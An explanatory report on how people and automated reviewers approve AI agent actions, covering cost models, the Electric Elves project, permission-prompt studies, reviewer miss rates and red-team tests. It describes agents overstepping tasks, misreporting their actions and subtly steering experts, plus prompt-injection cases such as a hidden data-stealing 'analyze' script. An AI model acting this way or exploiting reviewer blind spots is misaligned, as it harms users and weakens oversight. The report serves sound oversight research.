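If reviewers wrongly refuse 3% of safe refunds and each refusal costs $15, the extra cost is about $0.45 per prompt, which cancels the entire gain at a catch rate of 17%. A company that counts only the losses it prevented will therefore overestimate the value of its prompts.

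The estimate of H can largely determine the answer. Turan treats wrongly allowing an action as 50 times as bad as a needless prompt, and finds that asking about almost everything gives the lowest total loss. Turan chose that ratio and acknowledges that a smaller one would change the result. H also depends on whether anyone can repair the damage. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that two runs with the same risk of failure can differ greatly in how easy it is to recover from an error. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) separates the risk of failure from the value of intervening.

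### When a person should do the work instead

The prompt rule only compares asking with letting the agent proceed, so it can favor a prompt even when both options are bad. Suppose that, after discovering the merged households, the retailer now estimates a 5% chance that an action is dangerous. The expected harm is then $250 per action. A prompt with a 17% catch rate costs $0.40 and prevents $42.50 of that harm. The rule therefore favors the prompt, even though $207.50 of expected harm remains.

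Suppose a clerk can do the work for $20 per action and makes a $5,000 mistake once in a thousand actions. The clerk's mistakes add an average of $5 per action, for a total of $25. A prompt would need a catch rate of just over 90% to match that cost.

The same figures give two thresholds for p, much like Horvitz's thresholds for g. The agent should proceed alone when p is below the lower threshold, and the clerk should do the work when p is above the upper one.

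| Catch rate | Agent proceeds alone if p is below | A prompt is cheapest between | Clerk does the work if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.009% | 0.009% and 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 0.016% | 0.016% and 0.98% | 0.98% |
| 17% | 0.047% | 0.047% and 0.59% | 0.59% |
| 5% | 0.16% | 0.16% and 0.52% | 0.52% |

A lower catch rate narrows the range of risk in which a prompt is the best choice. With an inattentive reviewer, more of the safer actions should run without a prompt, and more of the riskier ones should be handed over to a person. Below a catch rate of 1.6%, a prompt is never the best choice.

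The $20 leaves out the time the clerk needs to learn what the agent has already done. If that takes an hour at $48 and ten refunds remain, it adds $4.80 to each. A handoff is still clearly better when p is 5%, but close to the upper threshold a short queue can make prompts the better choice. The clerk's error rate is also uncertain, since people who take over mid-task may do worse than usual.

### Long tasks and competing questions

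These rules treat each action separately. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, it gets ten steps in a row right only about 60% of the time, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Zhou and colleagues therefore ask where in a long task the user should check the agent's work.

Their model finds the schedule of checks with the lowest expected time. Each check takes some time, and if the user finds an error, they have to look back through the steps since the last check, correct the first wrong one and wait while the agent redoes the rest. Frequent checks waste time when the agent is accurate, and infrequent ones make errors slow to trace. The model calculates the schedule by working backward from the end of the task. In an experiment with 48 people and simulated agents, checks on this kind of schedule cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end,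 and 81% of participants preferred them.

The model assumes that users who check the work can tell whether it is correct, and that redoing a step fixes any mistake in it. These assumptions fit spreadsheet work better than refunds, because repeating a refund does not recover money sent to the wrong person.

An agent can also look for an answer itself before it interrupts anyone. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one person's attention. Each agent can search the records, ask, or get on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. Suppose the refund agent wants to know which J. Moreno placed an order. Let r be the chance that the records contain the answer, and a the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

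r × a × (1 − a)ᵏ ÷ [1 − r + r × (1 − a)ᵏ].

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the answer is there (r) and a 50% chance that a search finds it if it is (a). The first search then has a 30% chance of succeeding. That chance falls to 21% after one failure and 14% after two, because each failure makes it more likely that the answer isn't there. At some point, asking is a better choice than searching again.

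Wang and colleagues split the cost of asking into three parts: notifying the person, answering the question, and delaying the task. An agent with other work to do can benefit from asking sooner, because the person can answer while the agent keeps working. If a search succeeds in the meantime, the agent withdraws the question and the company incurs only the notification cost.

When agents share a person's attention, ranking each agent's question separately also cannot always give the best order, because answering one question delays all the others. Wang and colleagues' method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its average cost was within 0.07% of the optimum, and 18% to 31% below that of three common rules for when to ask. The method needs good estimates of how often searches succeed and how often the person is available, which a company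 introducing agents may not have.

### The Electric Elves

All these calculations assume that an answer will eventually arrive. A research group at the University of Southern California found out what happens when it doesn't. From June to December 2000, about ten members of the group each had a software agent, called Friday, that rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered its user for presentations. The project, Electric Elves, was originally about coordination among software agents. Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) recall in *Electric Elves* that the question of how much an agent should decide by itself came up unexpectedly.

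The first version of Friday learned from its user's past choices what to do and when to ask. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) report in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* that when Friday had learned to leave a decision to its user, it waited indefinitely, while the other participants sat in the meeting room without knowing whether the user would come.

The researchers then added a five-minute timeout, after which Friday decided for itself. One Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he was unwilling to give. A third delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. It was applying a learned rule correctly, but the rule left out the nuisance to everyone else.

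Indefinite waiting did not account for the harm that delay caused other people. The five-minute timeout limited the delay, but it was the same for every decision, however bad Friday's own choice might be. A wrong guess about lunch matters little, but cancelling a meeting affects the whole group.

### Asking until time T, then deciding

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice between asking and acting with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps that can give a decision to someone, take it back or gain more time. In their notation, H(5)A means that the human has five minutes to decide before the decision passes to the agent. Despite its name, such a strategy is closer to a pause than to a handoff, because the user settles one question and the agent remains responsible for the rest of its work.

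The expected utility of asking the user until time T and then letting the agent decide is

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [U(t) − W(t)] dt + S(T) × [A(T) − W(T)].

The symbols, slightly simplified from the original, have these meanings:

- EU is the expected utility of the strategy.
- t is the time since the agent asked, and T is the time at which it takes the decision back.
- P(t) is the probability density of the user's response time, so P(t) dt is the chance of an answer in a very short interval dt at time t.
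- U(t) is the expected quality of the user's decision at time t, allowing for the chance and cost of a mistake.
- W(t) is the total cost of having waited until time t.
- S(T) is the chance that the user still hasn't answered at time T.
- A(T) is the expected quality of the agent's decision at time T.

The integral covers every moment before T at which the user might answer. The second term covers the case where the user does not answer and the agent decides.

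Suppose Friday asks its user, ten minutes before a meeting, whether the user will attend. The user's decision is worth 100 points and Friday's is worth 40. Waiting loses no points until the meeting is due to start, then loses 10 points a minute while colleagues sit idle. The user takes an hour to answer on average and is equally likely to answer at any moment. Scerri and colleagues estimated an hour for users whom Friday contacted on a handheld computer, while people at a desk took about five minutes.

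If Friday decides at once, the result is worth 40 points. If it waits indefinitely, the user will eventually make a decision worth 100 points, but the delay is expected to subtract 508, for a net of −408. If Friday waits only until the meeting is due to start, there is a 15% chance that the user answers in time and an 85% chance that Friday has to decide, so the expected value is 49 points.

Friday can also postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if the user hasn't answered by the start time. The delay subtracts 5 points for annoyance but gives the user 25 minutes in all, which raises the chance of an answer to 34%. This strategy is worth 56 points after that deduction, more than either deciding at once or waiting indefinitely, because it gives the better decision-maker more time while limiting the inconvenience to everyone else.

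The advantage depends on how quickly the user tends to answer:

| User's average response time | Friday decides at once | Friday waits indefinitely | Friday asks until the start, then decides | Friday asks, postpones once, then decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 40 | 23 | 69 | 86 |
| 1 hour | 40 | −408 | 49 | 56 |
| 1 day | 40 | −14,200 | 40 | 36 |

Postponing helps most when an answer is likely to arrive in the added time. It is unnecessary when someone answers within a minute, and when someone takes a day, the extra 15 minutes will probably annoy people without producing an answer.

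The example also shows when Friday should take the decision back. Once the meeting is due to start, each additional minute of waiting loses 10 points. If the user takes an hour on average to answer, waiting another minute gives about a one-in-sixty chance of gaining 60 points, an expected gain of about 1 point, so Friday should stop waiting. If the user is at a desk and takes five minutes on average, the expected gain is about 12 points, so Friday should keep waiting. If the loss per minute and the chance of an answer stay constant, an agent for which waiting is worthwhile at first should keep waiting, however long it has already waited.

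Scerri and colleagues' own estimates give weaker support for postponing. They compared strategies for a small and a large meeting, with the user in each of three locations. Asking, postponing the meeting and then deciding did better than asking and then deciding in only one of the six cases, by 42.05 to 41.9. When the user was away from the department before a small meeting, it did worse, by 28.0 to 31.4. In their simple model, though, the user stayed in one place. Their deployed system also allowed for users moving, and it often postponed meetings to reduce its uncertainty before asking.

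That system used a Markov decision process, a method for planning a sequence of actions when their results are uncertain. This let it favor one long postponement over many short ones, and its designers effectively barred it from postponing the same meeting four times. Users could add rules, such as one forbidding the Friday agent to move meetings to lunchtime.

The agents monitored nearly 700 meetings over seven months. Scerri and colleagues report that after the change, the agents never repeated the earlier catastrophic mistakes and mostly erred by asking a few minutes too early. These results come from the people who built the system, who used it in a single office and did not run the old and new versions side by side. Some users also adapted to the agents, arriving a minute or two early so that Friday would not postpone the meeting.

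The retailer's agent can also delay, either by telling Moreno that the refund will take another day or by holding a disputed parcel in the warehouse. Both give an employee time to decide, so the agent doesn't have to guess.

### Catch rates that fall and reports that mislead

The prompt rule treats the catch rate as fixed. Scerri and colleagues assume that people's answers are correct, as do Wang and colleagues. In practice, confirmation fatigue may lower the catch rate. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of people reviewing code written by AI agents, found that repeat reviewers' approval rate rose from 27.9% in their earliest reviews to 42.4% in their latest, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Better code or better-informed trust could explain part of the shift, so it does not measure carelessness directly.

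Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for a set number of prompts and then gets steadily worse. When that number was 25, asking about all 125 actions let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while asking about only 64% of the actions let 42% of them through. An attacker could exploit this fatigue by burying one malicious action among dozens of harmless ones. Because the fatigue curve is an assumption, the simulation shows that more prompts can make a system less safe, but not how many are too many for real reviewers.

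Fatigue adds a second cost to each prompt by lowering the catch rate on later ones. Suppose the catch rate falls evenly from 17% to 5% over 50 prompts, or 0.24 percentage points per prompt. With $5 of expected harm per action, each prompt reduces the value of every later one by 1.2 cents. If 50 more prompts are coming anyway, an extra one now costs about $0.60 in missed dangers, plus the $0.40 for asking. The extra prompt may still be worth sending for a risky refund, but not for a routine one.

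A company can measure how often its reviewers catch bad actions instead of assuming a rate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing reviewers by adding known-bad actions to the approval queue. It also recommends capping each reviewer's workload.

A misleading report from the agent is harder to account for because it can distort several of the numbers at once. In Zhou and colleagues' first study, the most common agent error was a mismatch between what the agent said it had done and what it did. In one case, the activity list showed a click on July 4, but the screenshot showed July 9. If an agent wrongly writes "duplicate payment confirmed", an employee may read the report carefully and still approve the refund.

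The agent's report can also determine whether a prompt appears. Suppose the true chance of danger is 5%, but the software relies on the agent's own estimate of 0.01%. At a catch rate of 17%, the software calculates that a prompt would prevent $0.085 of harm, less than the $0.40 it costs, and lets the action through without one. The retailer needs to estimate p from records that the agent cannot alter.

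## Experiments on people approving agent actions

Whether an approval prompt is worth sending depends heavily on how often the reviewer catches a bad action. Experimenters measure this by showing people dangerous or unwanted actions and counting the refusals. The catch rates they report range from 14% to about two-thirds, probably largely because the experiments differ in how often a bad action appears and in what participants know about the test.

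### One dangerous command per session

The lowest figure comes from a study that Anthropic published in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and answered Claude Code's permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behavior the study measured.

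The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. With a sample this size, sampling error is about two percentage points either way, so chance cannot explain the gap.

The reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the reviewer allowed. It follows that both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110. In this study, having the testers check commands after the reviewer would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but 5% of those it missed, and two checks that tend to fail on the same cases protect less together than their separate catch rates suggest.

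The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's stayed flat. Anthropic does not say how many testers were in each group or whether it randomized when the command appeared. If people who clicked quickly also saw more prompts, part of the drop could be due to differences between testers rather than the number of prompts they had answered.

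The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to read a command than a developer whose own files are at risk. Some may also have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. Knowing about the evaluation may have made some testers more careful, but it gave them no reason to concentrate on the prompts. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how a worried administrator would treat a live database, but it is better evidence of how people answer prompts while trying to finish something else.

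Anthropic also sells the automated reviewer, the alternative to human approval, and it published the study in the announcement that made that reviewer the default. It argues there that the change lets agents work for longer without interruption. The count of approvals leaves little room for interpretation because Anthropic recorded them, but the choice of commands may have favored the automated reviewer, which was trained to recognize dangerous commands and should do well on clearly dangerous ones. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands, so nobody can calculate how much their vigilance would have interfered with safe work.

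Some evidence from real work supports the same conclusion. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of these sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

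### What the automated reviewer misses

The programmer Simon Willison accepts that the automated reviewer is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Blocking the other 89% is a large improvement if the agent only makes occasional careless mistakes, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had an 11% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 69% chance of succeeding at least once.

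Willison worries most about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material that it reads. Willison's weblog gives the example of a software package whose documentation tells the agent to prepare for running the tests by downloading some files with a tool that secretly steals data. Each command looks like ordinary setup, and Willison doubts that any version of the reviewer could stop this attack. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, instead of judging their actions one at a time.

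Anthropic had published error rates for an earlier version of the reviewer in March 2026:

| Test set | Number of actions | Type of error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic's employees | 10,000 | Blocked a harmless action | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Allowed a dangerous action | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send out confidential data | 1,000 | Allowed a dangerous action | 5.7% |

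The 17% miss rate comes from realistic cases, but it represents only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 17% is also not directly comparable with the 11% from August, because the commands differed and Anthropic had worked on the reviewer in between.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not mentioned overwriting the project's shared history. In other cases, the reviewer relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action.

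A stricter reviewer also blocks more harmless actions. Its fast first filter, used alone, missed only 6.6% of the 52 actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the second stage cut those false blocks to 0.4% but let more dangerous actions through. Anthropic described the result as arguably a step backward for anyone who reads every command carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

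When dangerous actions are rare, even a 0.4% false alarm rate can make most blocks mistaken. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions and 100 of them are dangerous. At the March error rates, the reviewer would block 83 of the dangerous actions and about 400 harmless ones, so five out of six blocks would be mistakes. This is tolerable if a mistaken block only makes the agent try another way. If every block went to a person, that person would again be answering mostly needless prompts.

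Outside companies have since tested the reviewer with deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer against those that succeeded, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it protects. Apollo then used a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened reviewer caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version would have missed, but missed about 2% of those that the earlier version would have caught. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were designed to be unusually hard, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

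Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tested prompt injection in 72 scenarios, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models running with the automated reviewer. With the reviewer off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, so the reviewer had almost nothing left to catch. A reviewer made a larger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks on that model succeeded 19.03% of the time when it had full access and 5.83% when OpenAI's own automated reviewer checked its actions. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

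The attackers had developed their methods against an older Claude model and did not adapt them to the models under test, as a determined criminal could. Willison asked for more independent confirmation. Some independent evidence is less favorable. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites a separate stress test in which automated permission systems missed some dangerous actions when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous.

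### A game with many threats

People did much better in a browser game where they had limited time to approve or deny commands from an imaginary coding agent. They lost points for approving threats and for blocking safe commands, and the game could freeze for a few seconds after an error. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) analyzed over 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions.

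The average player caught 66.3% of the threats, nearly five times the rate in Anthropic's study. But about 34% of the commands in the game were threats, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command, sometimes after dozens of safe ones. The players also knew that the goal was to spot threats. Both differences should raise the catch rate, and their effects can't be separated using the game's data.

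The gap is wider when similar commands are compared. Players caught about 88% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on a computer, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of commands that were also clearly dangerous. The two groups and the exact commands differed, but a gap this wide suggests that most people who work with code can recognize such a command when they look for one. Testing reviewers' knowledge of dangerous commands would therefore be a poor predictor of how many they will catch during routine work.

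Many players who were looking for threats still missed the less obvious ones. They missed 35% of the commands that read files outside the agent's task, such as stored passwords for cloud services. They missed `npm run analyze` most often, 64.7% of the time. This command runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze", and in the game that script also sent data to an outside address. Players missed it even though the agent's log showed the full script just above the prompt. Three threats were hidden behind familiar script names in this way, and players missed them 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to steal data or run hostile code.

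Players also refused many safe commands. They refused 45% of the time when asked to approve deleting a folder of temporary build files, which developers do routinely. Although 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Some of the others blocked everything. A high catch rate can therefore come from general suspicion as well as good judgment. In a business, reviewers this suspicious would delay refunds owed to many customers.

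### Habituation and rare dangers

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that happens repeatedly without consequence. For example, people who move next to a railway soon stop noticing the trains. Approval prompts can have the same effect because they look alike and approving one usually has no visible result except that work continues. After enough prompts, a reviewer may approve one before reading it.

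A habituated reviewer may pay attention again as soon as something changes, whereas a tired one needs a rest. The retailer could therefore make an employee type the amount of a refund, but only when it is unusually large, because typing every amount would become a habit too.

Rarity affects even a reviewer who reads every prompt. Suppose an employee notices a warning sign, such as a new bank account, that is R times as common among dangerous refunds as among safe ones. As before, let p be the share of actions that are dangerous, H the harm from approving a dangerous one, and L the loss from refusing a safe one. Refusing has the lower expected cost if

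R > [(1 − p) ÷ p] × [L ÷ H].

Suppose refusing a safe refund loses $15 and approving a dangerous one does $5,000 of harm. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, the threshold is about 3, so a sign that is only twice as common among dangerous refunds as among safe ones does not justify refusing. When 34% of actions are dangerous, as in the game, the threshold falls to 0.006. The employee should then refuse unless the evidence is at least about 170 times as common among safe actions as among dangerous ones. Someone who refuses less often when dangerous actions are rarer may therefore be responding sensibly to the odds.

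This cannot explain most of what happened in Anthropic's study. A clearly dangerous command should exceed a threshold of 3 many times over for anyone who reads and understands it. The testers who approved one probably did not read it, did not understand it, or did not care what happened in a test environment.

Rarity also affects what people look at. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001), a review of cockpit research, reports that people are relatively poor monitors and often fail to detect critical events. Pilots of highly automated aircraft had largely stopped scanning all their instruments and instead checked particular ones to confirm what they expected. This saves effort when the automation is right, but an unexpected action may show up only on an instrument that nobody is checking.

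In Anthropic's study, fifty safe prompts could both habituate testers and teach them that prompts are nearly always safe. The game partly separates these two effects because threats remained common throughout. Players missed fewer threats over the first few commands, then missed more toward the end of each session. The rarity of threats cannot explain that increase, though Wauters suggests that players may have been rushing to beat the clock.

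The best remedy depends on the main cause. If it is rarity, adding known-bad test actions to the queue should help, because reviewers will expect to find some. If it is habituation, shorter queues and more varied prompts should help more. An experiment could separate the two causes by varying the number of prompts and the share of dangerous ones independently, which neither of these studies did.

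### Pilots who had to consent

Aviation researchers studied a similar arrangement, called management by consent, long before AI agents existed. Under this arrangement, an aircraft's automation proposes an action and cannot carry it out until the pilot agrees. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse or intervene.

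Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, describe two kinds of conflict. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong, such as an order to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is acceptable, but the automation carries it out in an unexpected way or does more or less than the pilot expects.

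The pilots often failed to notice the conflicts, especially under time pressure. They did worst on implementation conflicts, particularly those in which the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback and to the pilots' difficulty in predicting what the automation would do. Pilots can check an altitude against the instruction that requested it, but no instruction prompts them to check for an extra action.

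In one example from Olson's review, when a pilot changes the landing runway, some flight computers delete all the altitude limits the pilot had set for the approach, since those limits may no longer apply. Pilots don't expect this, so they often don't look for it. The refund agent could cause a similar surprise if merging two accounts also erased one customer's delivery instructions. An employee approving "merge duplicate accounts" would be checking whether the accounts belong to the same person, and might not notice the deletion.

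Similarly, the "analyze" script in the browser game did what its name described and then something else. In both cases, the reviewer had a good reason to approve the part they expected. A prompt that lists every effect of an action should help if the list is short enough to read. Olson describes a simulator study in which nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was crowded with similar-looking numbers.

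*Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999) found that pilots with high trust in air traffic control were worse at detecting conflicts, but so were pilots with low trust in the automation. Telling reviewers to distrust an agent may therefore not help them catch more problems.

The pilots were trained professionals in a realistic simulator, which makes them a useful comparison for Anthropic's paid testers. The experiment shows that people can fail to give informed consent even when problems are common and the consent procedure works as designed. Because every descent contained a conflict, it does not show how often pilots would miss a rare one.

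### Permissions with boundaries

If people read prompts poorly, one response is to send fewer prompts and make each answer cover more actions. A standing grant for a whole tool does this, but it means approving actions nobody has seen. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a program that offers narrower grants. For each tool call, ConLeash identifies where the data comes from, where it is going, how sensitive it is and what the call will do to it. The user can then allow, for instance, searches within the sales folder. Later searches there run without a prompt, but a search of the user's whole home directory triggers a new one.

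Users can also write rules that no later approval can override, such as a ban on sending files from outside the project to external recipients. ConLeash tracks data as it moves from tool to tool. If the agent finds a confidential file, compresses it and tries to email the archive, ConLeash blocks the email even though the user has already allowed the agent to use the email tool.

Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 recorded sequences of tool calls. It let 98.3% of the harmless calls through without asking and caught 99.4% of those that exceeded the user's permission. In 50 recordings of real agent sessions, it detected 278 of 291 boundary crossings (95.5%). Both tests measured only the software, on records its designers assembled. When ConLeash detects a crossing, it usually asks the user, who may still approve a dangerous action.

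Sixteen people then tried both ConLeash and ordinary permission prompts. With ConLeash, they gave standing permissions with boundaries 3.5 times as often as they gave unlimited ones with the ordinary prompts. Fifteen preferred ConLeash, and the other had no preference. All sixteen trusted it more than a system in which an AI model decides. These results suggest that people will use narrower grants when a program offers them. But if people give more grants, the agent could end up with more authority overall or less, even though each grant is narrower. Users' preferences also don't measure how many bad actions they would catch.

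### Rules written in advance

Yan measured which actions people allowed an imaginary assistant to take. The participants, 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry, supervised the assistant through one day of email, travel and shopping. It proposed 18 actions, 11 of which were necessary for its tasks. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond those tasks and included reading private messages and buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

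One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that an AI model had not allowed, which included all seven cases of overreach. The third group first chose a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Result | Person approves every action | AI model sorts actions first | Person writes rules first |
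|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment for the particular actions and their order, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the AI model, but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Writing rules didn't reliably save time over a single day, although it might over many.

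The main reason is that participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the overreach came back to them as prompts. They approved two-thirds of those prompts. Participants approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. In the private information category, "never" would have blocked all the overreach without stopping any necessary action, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

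It is less clear why rule-writers approved more of the prompts they saw. Writing a rule may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. The comparison may also be uneven, because anyone who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, so those prompts went to more permissive people. Yan's data aren't enough to test these explanations. Participants in all three groups reported similarly high control, so feeling in control did not indicate better protection.

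The second group's results bear on confirmation fatigue. The AI model removed eight necessary actions from the queue, so overreach made up 70% of that group's prompts instead of 39%. The group still approved slightly more of the overreach than people who saw all 18 actions. Seeing fewer prompts, with a higher share of overreach, did not make people noticeably stricter in a session of about eleven minutes. Many may have read the prompts and liked the proposed actions. Over 80% of each group approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had requested but which could do little harm.

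Overreach is therefore a broader category than danger, and a participant who approved $12 travel insurance had not necessarily made a mistake. The day was imaginary, so nobody could lose real money or messages. Yan also recruited extra people for the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, but the result was similar among the 94 people from the original sample.

### Fewer, better-timed checks

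An agent can also ask people to check several steps at once. Zhou and colleagues designed their scheduling model in response to complaints from eight people they had watched using existing agents. Seven disliked checking only at the end, when an early misunderstanding had spoiled the rest of the work. Six said they were unsure when to look, even though they could take control at any time. But one said they would rather do the task themselves than check every step.

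In the experiment with 48 people, the model's schedule saved time compared with a single check at the end, but the experiment did not include an approval prompt before every action. Its main measure was time, so it cannot show whether people would refuse dangerous commands more often.

### When people adopt the agent's choice

All these experiments count an approval as a mistake, or at least as something the user had not asked for. But many proposals have no clearly wrong answer, and an agent can still influence which answer a person chooses. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports an experiment on 50 professional analysts who used Claude Code to study an advice program for farmers. They had to estimate the program's effect and recommend whether to expand or end it.

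The analysis involved four decisions, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. A coin flip for each decision determined which option the agent would favor. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), hidden instructions required the agent to argue honestly for its side, never falsify data, and change its mind if the data clearly favored the other option. The analysts did not know that the agent had an assigned preference.

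The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some may have had no strong opinion and seen no reason to argue. But *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, also looked at analysts who had already taken a side. They were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

The effect on the final recommendation was less certain. The agent's preference on that question moved recommendations by an estimated 17 percentage points, which could have been chance. In an analysis that Herdağdelen and colleagues treat as exploratory, the agent's preferences on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This suggests that an agent can affect a conclusion through the choices that lead up to it, even if a person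 makes the final decision.

Afterward, more than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. A log of expert approvals and sensible reasons would have hidden most of the agent's influence. Reviewers who are asked to justify their approvals may therefore give good explanations without having judged independently.

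The study is small, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in 55% of analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. Taking the agent away would probably have made the work worse. The researchers suggest that it should instead present the best case for both options, or ask for the user's opinion before giving its own. For example, the refund agent could show an employee the records of both J. Morenos and ask which one is owed the money before it proposes a payment.

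## Usage records and interviews about approval in daily work

The 1,053 testers in Anthropic's experiment had none of their own files at risk, whereas records from daily work cover people who do have files at risk, and deadlines as well. Nobody has marked which recorded actions were dangerous, though, so the records show how often people approve actions but seldom whether they should have.

### What Claude Code's records show

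Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts in March 2026 and 97% in August. Anthropic does not explain the increase. Users may have become less attentive, the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands, or newer users may behave differently.

The approval rate also leaves out every action that ran without a prompt. Many users have arranged for that to happen:

| What users did | Share |
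|---|---|
| Wrote a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Allowed every shell command | 5% |
| Allowed every script in a language such as Python, which is almost as broad | Another 43% |
| Turned prompts off at some point, or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% of users |
| Began with prompts turned off | 25% of interactive sessions |

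Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether the 5% and the 43% are shares of all command-line users or only of those who wrote a rule. If they are shares of all command-line users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that covers almost any command. If they are shares of those who wrote a rule, about a quarter of all users wrote such a broad one.

OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with the word "python". One person's settings always allowed a command that starts a second agent with its safeguards turned off.

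Rules like these make the 97% figure slightly more worrying, because they remove routine commands from the queue and the remaining prompts should include a larger share of unusual ones. But a developer can reasonably turn prompts off when running an agent on a disposable virtual machine, and the published figures don't separate that case from turning them off on a company's live server.

### Why a high approval rate doesn't prove inattention

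Users who read every prompt will still approve nearly all of them if nearly all are safe. Suppose one action in a thousand is dangerous, and users refuse 3% of the safe ones because they want something done differently. They would approve 97.0% of prompts if they caught none of the dangerous actions, and 96.9% if they caught all of them. These rates are too close to tell how many dangerous actions users catch.

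OpenAI's automated reviewer, which doesn't get tired, shows the same thing in practice. It examines actions that a coding agent wants to take outside its sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. In an illustrative count by Trębacz and colleagues, 720 of an agent's 10,000 actions needed review, and the reviewer approved 713 (99%). Yet when OpenAI tested it on artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, it refused 90.3%.

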